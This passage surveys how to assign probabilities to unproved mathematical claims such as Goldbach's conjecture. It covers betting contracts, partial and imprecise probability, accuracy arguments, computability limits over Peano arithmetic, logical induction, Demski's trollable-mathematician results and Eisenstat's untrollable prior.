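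A third contract gives another price for Goldbach's conjecture. An agent that sells a ticket on "not p" for 0.2 gains 0.2 if no counterexample ever appears and loses 0.8 if one does, which amounts to betting on the conjecture at a price of 0.8. If inquiry covers every even number, 0.8 is also the agent's confidence that the conjecture is true. The same opinions therefore lead to prices of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the contract.

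### Partial and imprecise prices

One can also report two numbers instead of choosing a single contract. Negri's *partial probability* of a sentence is a pair (x, y), where x is the probability that it is true, y is the probability that it is false, and x + y may be less than 1. Suppose an event counts as happening when a die shows 2 or 4, as not happening when it shows 5, and as uncertain otherwise. Its partial probability is (1/3, 1/6). For Goldbach's conjecture, the earlier weights give (0.3, 0.2). The pairs are only partially ordered. A sentence with the pair (0.5, 0.4) has more in its favour than Goldbach's conjecture but also more against it.

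Negri replaces classical two-valued logic with Kleene's three-valued logic and proves a counterpart of the Dutch book theorem for partial bets. With the weights above, "p or not p" has probability 0.5 of being true in both Kleene's logic and intuitionistic logic. Its double negation also gets 0.5 in Kleene's logic, where "not" exchanges the two numbers, but it gets 1 in intuitionistic logic.

*Imprecise probability* represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The agent buys a ticket on a statement at the lowest probability these functions give it and sells at the highest. The idea goes back to George Boole, who noticed that known probabilities often determine only a range for an unknown one. An agent that knows only that A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.7 could buy a ticket on "A and B" at 0.3 and sell one at 0.6. Such an agent avoids sure loss if at least one coherent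 assignment lies within all its ranges, since no trade at its prices has a negative average gain under that assignment.

This offers little protection against someone who knows more arithmetic. If only the true digit of π counts as possible, a safe range must include 1 for that digit and 0 for each of the others. To be completely safe, an agent that does not know the digit must therefore use the full range from 0 to 1 for all ten digits. It would then never buy a bet at a positive price or sell one below 1, which amounts to not betting.

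### Accuracy without betting

Judging beliefs by their accuracy might avoid all these questions about contracts. Bradley (2017) explains in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls* that Williams extended the accuracy argument to non-classical logics using the same geometry as Paris's theorem. If an agent's degrees of belief are not a weighted average of the possible truth values, some weighted average is closer to the truth in every case. The table gives the squared distance from four pairs of beliefs about p and "not p" to each possible pair of truth values.

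| Beliefs | Truth (0, 0) | Truth (1, 0) | Truth (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The beliefs in the second row are more accurate than those in the first in every column, so 0.7 and 0.5 are bad beliefs whichever logic is correct. If (0, 0) is a possible truth, no pair is more accurate than 0.3 and 0.2 in all three columns. If (0, 0) is impossible, 0.55 and 0.45 are more accurate in both remaining columns. The accuracy argument therefore depends on which cases are possible, as the betting argument does.

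The accuracy argument also needs a stronger reason for including (0, 0). A classical mathematician can agree that neither ticket pays if nobody settles the question, because those are the terms of the contract. But for the accuracy argument, (0, 0) must represent what a fully informed agent would believe, and a classical mathematician thinks that such an agent would be certain of either p or "not p". Gil Sanchez and colleagues report Williams's observation that when a ticket's payoff differs from the ideal degree of belief, avoiding Dutch books may conflict with having degrees of belief that are a weighted average of the ideal ones. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture stays open forever, the ticket pays nothing, but the conjecture is true and the ideal degree of belief is 1.

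Gil Sanchez and colleagues also doubt that a single degree of belief determines a fair price when there are more than two truth values. If tickets also pay half when a sentence is half true, the agent needs a separate degree of belief for each truth value. If "nobody settles it" is a third value for Goldbach's conjecture, the degrees of belief are 0.3 for true, 0.5 for unsettled and 0.2 for false. The fair price is the average payoff, which is 0.3 if an unsettled ticket pays nothing and 0.55 if it pays half.

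### Acting before a proof arrives

Someone who has to act cannot always choose a convenient contract. Suppose an engineer can install a fast program that works only if a conjecture p is true. It earns 10 if p is true and loses 20 if p is false, while the existing program earns 0. The engineer's probabilities for the end of the year are as follows.

| By the end of the year | p true | p false |
|---|---|---|
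| someone proves p | 0.30 | 0 |
| someone refutes p | 0 | 0.20 |
| still open | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The probability that p is true is 0.75, so installing the program today has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. The engineer should therefore install it. If arithmetic settles p, an agent whose beliefs are coherent with all of arithmetic would do better, but only because it would already know whether p is true, which doesn't help the engineer decide.

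The value of p in a Heyting algebra shows that the conjecture is open and which stages would settle it, but it does not weigh the gain of 10 against the loss of 20. The intuitionistic probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 cover only the first two rows and give 3 − 4 = −1. The last row adds 3.5, but the engineer can calculate this only by estimating how likely p is to be true if it stays open.

If the engineer knows only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.8, the expected value can be anywhere from −11 to 4. A cautious engineer who decides by the worst value would keep the old program, while a bold one who decides by the best would install the new one. Hosni and Landes quote John Maynard Keynes's view that the need to act makes us behave as if we had calculated a probability, even when we have no basis for one.

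The engineer's probabilities may also be incoherent, as those of most real agents probably are. Under a rule that Pruss (2014) considers for this situation, an agent comparing several bets divides the possibilities into the fewest cases in which every bet has a fixed payoff, and uses its probabilities for those cases. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B, but gives 0.2 to "both", 0.3 to "only A", 0.4 to "only B" and 0.1 to "neither". At the single-ticket prices, buying tickets on A and on B and selling one on "A and B" costs 1.1. This combination pays 1 unless both sentences are false, so the agent uses the four cases to value it at 0.9 and declines. Pruss notes that the rule protects some, but not all, inconsistent agents from Dutch books.

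If waiting until the end of the year is possible, the engineer needs the full table. There is a 0.2 probability that someone will refute p by then, in which case the engineer will keep the old program and avoid a loss of 20. In every other case, the engineer will install the new program as before. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the engineer should wait if the delay costs less than that. The single probability of 0.75 is enough to choose between the programs today but not to calculate the value of waiting, which depends on how likely someone is to prove or refute p in time.

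## What a computable agent can achieve under each approach

The engineer's table of probabilities is useful only if someone can calculate the probabilities. A probability assignment is *computable* if there is a program that takes any sentence and any margin of error, and halts with a number within that margin of the sentence's probability. The definition sets no limit on running time, so a computable assignment may still take too long to calculate to be useful in practice.

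Two conditions are weaker than computability. An assignment is *computable in the limit* if a program can print, for each sentence, an endless sequence of estimates that converges to the sentence's probability, though nothing indicates how close the latest estimate is. An assignment is *arithmetically definable* if a formula of arithmetic describes its values. Every assignment that is computable in the limit is arithmetically definable, but many arithmetically definable assignments are not computable even in the limit. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Antoine Mercier, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Elijah Spiegel ask which of these conditions a coherent assignment over PA can meet. The answer depends on the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of a general claim to the probabilities of its instances.

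### With the Gaifman condition

Only one coherent assignment over PA satisfies the Gaifman condition. It gives 1 to every sentence that is true of the natural numbers and 0 to every other sentence. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers.

1. Take a sentence of the form "some number has property φ", where a program can check φ for any given number. If it is true, PA proves it by checking an example, so it has probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes every instance. "At least one of 0, 1, …, n has property φ" then has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition the whole sentence does too.
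2. Since P(not A) = 1 − P(A), the negations of these sentences also get 1 if they are true and 0 if they are false.
3. Now put "some number" in front of sentences that step 2 covers. If the result is true, one of its instances is true and already has probability 1. If it is false, all its instances have probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the sentence. Alternating steps 2 and 3 reaches every sentence of arithmetic.

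The printed version has two errors that don't affect the theorem. It multiplies the probabilities of incompatible sentences instead of adding them, and it derives step 1 from coherence alone. Step 1 also needs the Gaifman condition, because without it a coherent assignment may give a positive probability to a false sentence of this form, such as "PA is inconsistent".

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths. If one did, we could use it to construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. An assignment that coincides with truth is therefore not arithmetically definable, let alone computable.

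Some theories imply the Gaifman condition without stating it. Gaifman and Snir allowed only models whose objects are the natural numbers, and let the models differ on empirical matters, such as which ravens are black. In each of these models, "some raven is not black" is true exactly when the raven with some particular number is not black. Because the measure on models is countably additive, the probability of the sentence is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n ravens is not black, as the condition requires.

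Gaifman and Snir knew their probability assignments were not definable. They proposed to count an assignment as definable if it gives definable values to sentences such as "raven 3 is black and raven 5 is not", since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this criterion covers only sentences without substantial arithmetic, even though arithmetic was added to the language to assign probabilities to richer hypotheses.

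### Without the Gaifman condition

Dropping the condition makes coherence over PA possible in the limit. A completion of PA can be built by going through a list of all sentences and adding each one to the axioms, or its negation if the axioms and earlier additions refute it. Giving the completion's members probability 1 and all other sentences 0 is coherent.

No program can follow these instructions exactly, because no program can always tell whether a refutation exists. But on day n a program can search all proofs of up to n characters and act as if there were no others. If the first sentence has a refutation, the program's decision about that sentence is final once it finds the refutation. Otherwise the decision is final from the start. Once the first decision is final, the decision about the second sentence settles in the same way, and so on down the list.

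An agent that assigns only 0s and 1s cannot learn by conditioning, so Mercier and colleagues average several completions. For example, one completion can start from "raven 1 is black" and another from "raven 1 is not black", with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Seeing the raven then moves all the weight to the completion that matches its color. Such assignments were already known to exist, since *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes Demski's 2012 prior as coherent and computably approximable.

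Mercier and colleagues still find this unsatisfactory, because the program's output never shows how far its estimate is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they can often say how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows.

They then prove that no coherent assignment over PA is computable. If a program could compute one, it could trace a path through the tree described earlier, in which each node divides its weight between the next sentence and its negation. Starting at the root, the program would compute the weights of both branches more and more precisely until one was clearly positive, then follow that branch. At least one must be positive, because the two add up to the node's weight, which is positive. A path that contradicted PA would reach a node of weight 0, so the program's path would be a completion of PA. But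 by a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can compute a completion of PA.

Estimates that approach each probability only from below would not help. If P(not A) is at least 0.3, then P(A) is at most 0.7, so lower bounds that converge to P(A) and P(not A) would together determine P(A) to any precision.

### An argument that covers both camps

A simpler argument shows why PA has no computable completion, and it applies to algebraic truth values as well as probabilities. Suppose a program D answers "yes" or "no" to every sentence of arithmetic, answering "yes" to everything PA proves and "no" to everything PA refutes. It may give either answer to sentences independent of PA. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "D answers 'no' to G".

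- If D answers "yes" to G, PA can go through D's finite computation and refute G. D should therefore have answered "no".
- If D answers "no" to G, PA can prove G in the same way. D should therefore have answered "yes".

So no such program exists. Logicians call the provable and the refutable sentences *computably inseparable*. The argument works for any consistent theory that can reproduce finite computations. It also follows that no program can compute a completion of PA, because that program could serve as D by answering "yes" to the members of the completion and "no" to everything else.

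A computable assignment that gave every theorem 1 and every refutable sentence 0 would also provide a D, which could estimate a sentence's value to within 0.1 and answer "yes" if the estimate was above 1/2. This argument does not use additivity, so it also applies to belief functions, necessity measures and fuzzy truth values. The same D would still work if theorems only had to have values of at least 0.7 and refutable sentences values of at most 0.3.

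The argument doesn't need excluded middle, because Heyting arithmetic (HA) can reproduce the same computations and D always gives one of its two answers. Under Weatherson's first two axioms, the theorems of HA have probability 1 and the sentences it refutes have probability 0. Therefore, no program can compute an intuitionistic probability over HA.

A program can't compute a valuation in a finite Heyting algebra either, if the algebra has at least two elements and the valuation gives theorems of HA the top value and refutable sentences the bottom value. Such a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by answering "yes" exactly when the value was the top, and no program can do this. In an infinite algebra, the value of each sentence can be the class of sentences equivalent to it. A program can then name the value by printing the sentence, but no program can tell in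 general whether that value is the top.

### Sentences without arithmetic

Programs can decide what follows in propositional logic, but the two approaches differ in how much computation this takes. Recognising classical tautologies is coNP-complete. One row of the truth table in which a formula is false shows that it is not a tautology, and a program can check that row quickly. For intuitionistic logic, the counterpart of such a row is a Kripke frame with a stage at which the formula fails, and for some formulas even the smallest such frame is exponentially large.

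This fits the earlier result that recognising intuitionistic theorems is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem cannot be much easier than its classical counterpart because, by Glivenko's theorem, a program for intuitionistic logic can test whether a formula is a classical tautology by putting "not not" in front of the formula. But nobody has proved that the intuitionistic problem is harder.

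The algebraic approach takes less computation for a different task, evaluating compound sentences. Once we have fixed a small algebra and the values of the sentence letters, meet preservation lets us find the value of a compound sentence with one operation per connective. Finding its probability can take far longer. Even if the letters are probabilistically independent and each has probability 1/2, we have to count the rows of the truth table in which the sentence is true, and no known method does this quickly for every sentence.

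### Ways around the barrier

One way to avoid the inseparability argument is to consider fewer sentences. Mercier and colleagues note that Gaifman and Snir's assignments can be computable if every quantifier in the language has an explicit bound, as in "some number below 10^100". But a finite check settles every arithmetical sentence of this kind, so a coherent agent has no doubts about any of them. A coherent agent also has no doubts about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, since Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide all its sentences. Nobody can state Goldbach's conjecture in this arithmetic, because it has no formula for "n is prime".

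An agent that treats quantified sentences as atoms keeps the whole language but ignores part of its structure. It has to respect only propositional logic, which a program can do. As in Garber's and Gaifman's systems, the agent can miss that one sentence is equivalent to the conjunction of two others. Mercier and colleagues end by suggesting a norm of this kind: an agent that has learned A and "A implies B" must be certain of B. If "A implies B" means "not A, or B", every assignment that is coherent over propositional logic already meets this norm, so the norm leaves most of the problem open.

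Logical induction keeps the language and its structure but achieves coherence only in the limit. This makes convergence slow, as described earlier, and also limits what the agent can learn about general laws. Goldbach's conjecture is a *Π₁ sentence*, meaning that it has the form "every number has property φ", where a program can check φ for any given number. The twin prime conjecture is a *Π₂ sentence*. It states that for every number there is a larger one with a property that a program can check.

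Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a conflict between Π₁ and Π₂ sentences at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises. Suppose a program's estimates converge, the limits satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and every true Π₁ sentence has a limit of 1. Then some short, true Π₂ sentences have limits as close to 0 as we like.

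For example, let S be the self-referential Π₂ sentence "on infinitely many days, the program's estimate for S is below 0.01".

1. Suppose S is false. Then there is some day d from which the estimate is never below 0.01.
2. "From day d on, the estimate for S is never below 0.01" is then a true Π₁ sentence, so its limit is 1.
3. That sentence implies "not S", so the limit for S is 0. But estimates that never fall below 0.01 cannot converge to 0, so S must be true after all.
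4. Since S is true, its estimate is below 0.01 on infinitely many days, and the limit is at most 0.01.

We can replace 0.01 with any smaller fraction. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no program can approximate the prior of Hutter and colleagues, even in the limit. Their own inductors, by contrast, assign a limiting probability below 1 to true Π₁ sentences that are formally independent, such as the consistency of PA.

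### Misleading an agent with true theorems

An agent that respects only propositional logic could try to approach full coherence by conditioning on each theorem as it finds a proof. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) warns that the agent's beliefs may swing wildly instead of settling down. Bayesian agents do well when their prior includes the true hypothesis, but no computable assignment is consistent with everything PA proves, so a computable prior contains no correct hypothesis about arithmetic.

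In the forum post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018), Demski shows how someone could exploit this. The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. If a computable agent is coherent over propositional logic, gives no theorem of PA probability 0, and is unsure about a sentence x, a *troll* can manipulate its probability for x by revealing only theorems of PA. (For simplicity, this assumes that the agent's probabilities are exact fractions.)

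1. There is a theorem t such that P(t given x) is at most 1/2. If there were not, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, so a program could separate the two.
2. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". The troll shows the agent a proof of this implication.
3. Conditioning on the implication removes the cases in which x is true and t is false. These make up at least half the weight of x. The cases in which x is false keep all their weight, so the odds on x fall by at least half.

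To raise the probability of x, the troll does the same with "not x". If every lesson exactly halves the odds, three lessons lower the probability of x from 1/2 to 1/9, and ten lower it to 1/1025. Twenty lessons in the other direction then raise it to 1024/1025. For some formally independent sentences, the troll can continue forever. If PA proves or refutes x, the troll can push the agent's probability arbitrarily close to the wrong value until the agent sees the proof or refutation.

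Learning Fermat's little theorem lowered the probability that n is prime in the same way. According to the inseparability argument, no computable prior of this kind is safe, however carefully someone designs it. Demski compares the effect to someone coming to doubt the axiom of choice after hearing of the Banach–Tarski paradox. The paradox, which is proved using that axiom, is that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces that form two balls of the original size.

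Demski's own version of the proof concerns an agent that conditions on "PA proves t" instead of t itself. He hoped an agent's earlier self would endorse such changes. But the troll can manipulate this agent too, for a large class of sentences.

The agent might defend itself by allowing for how the troll selects theorems, just as someone who sees only the balls that another person picks out of a pit should not take their colours as typical of the rest. Demski's *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches a result that blocks some defences of this sort and suggests that manipulation is fairly easy. Even a troll with too little computing power to find theorems that halve the odds can use weaker ones. If each theorem reduces the odds by a tenth, 44 theorems reduce them to less than a hundredth of their original value.

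Demski worries less about hostile strangers than about an agent's own proof search, which might happen to find theorems in a misleading order. Logical inductors avoid endless swings because they do not learn by conditioning on theorems. Their prices converge regardless of the order in which the deductive process proves theorems.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way to update by conditioning without the endless swings in probability. Demski's account of this method, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, starts from his own random theories but requires only consistency in propositional logic.

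1. Draw sentences and discard contradictory ones as before, giving each sentence A a positive chance μ(A) of coming up in a draw. These weights add up to 1, and the probability of A is still the chance that the process eventually keeps it.
2. Treat the sequence of sentences kept as the order in which a prover will announce them.
3. When the prover announces its nth theorem, condition on the event that this theorem is the nth sentence in the sequence.

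The last step distinguishes Eisenstat's agent from an ordinary Bayesian. The Bayesian conditions on the truth of "x implies t", which favours "not x" because the implication is true whenever x is false. Eisenstat's agent conditions on "x implies t" being the next sentence announced, and then calculates what further random draws would add to the sentences announced so far.

If μ(x) is 0.1 and nothing announced so far settles x, the next draw is x with probability at least 0.1, because discarding contradictory sentences can only increase the share of those that remain. The probability of x therefore cannot fall below 0.1, and it cannot rise above 0.9 if "not x" also has weight 0.1. Each lesson "x implies t" adds another way to exclude x, since the process may draw "not t" first. But the weights of all these "not t" sentences add up to less than 1, so even infinitely many lessons cannot push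 the probability of x below 0.1, whereas ten lessons could push the ordinary Bayesian's probability below 0.001.

A program can compute these probabilities to any precision, and they converge even for sentences that the prover never settles. To see why, note that some finite set of sentences includes A and has nearly all the weight. These sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the prover rules out no more combinations. From then on, the process almost always draws A, or something in the set that decides A, before later announcements outside the set can matter. The limit depends on which sentences the prover announces but not on their order. If the prover eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA. It is computable in the limit, which is the best that the theorem of Mercier and colleagues allows.

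The protection is weak for most sentences. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that because the weights add up to 1, only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level, such as fewer than 100 above 0.01. If a sentence or its negation has a weight below 0.01, the guarantee allows the sentence's probability to go below 0.01 or above 0.99 before a proof arrives. Someone could give the largest weights to the sentences that matter most, but they would have to choose them in advance, and mathematicians often care about infinite families of sentences.

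The prior also depends on the false assumption that random draws will eventually settle every sentence, although a prover that works from PA will never settle the independent ones. Convergence is also a much weaker guarantee than a logical inductor offers, because it does not require the agent to recognise patterns among theorems well before their proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues regard recognising these patterns early as the real difficulty.
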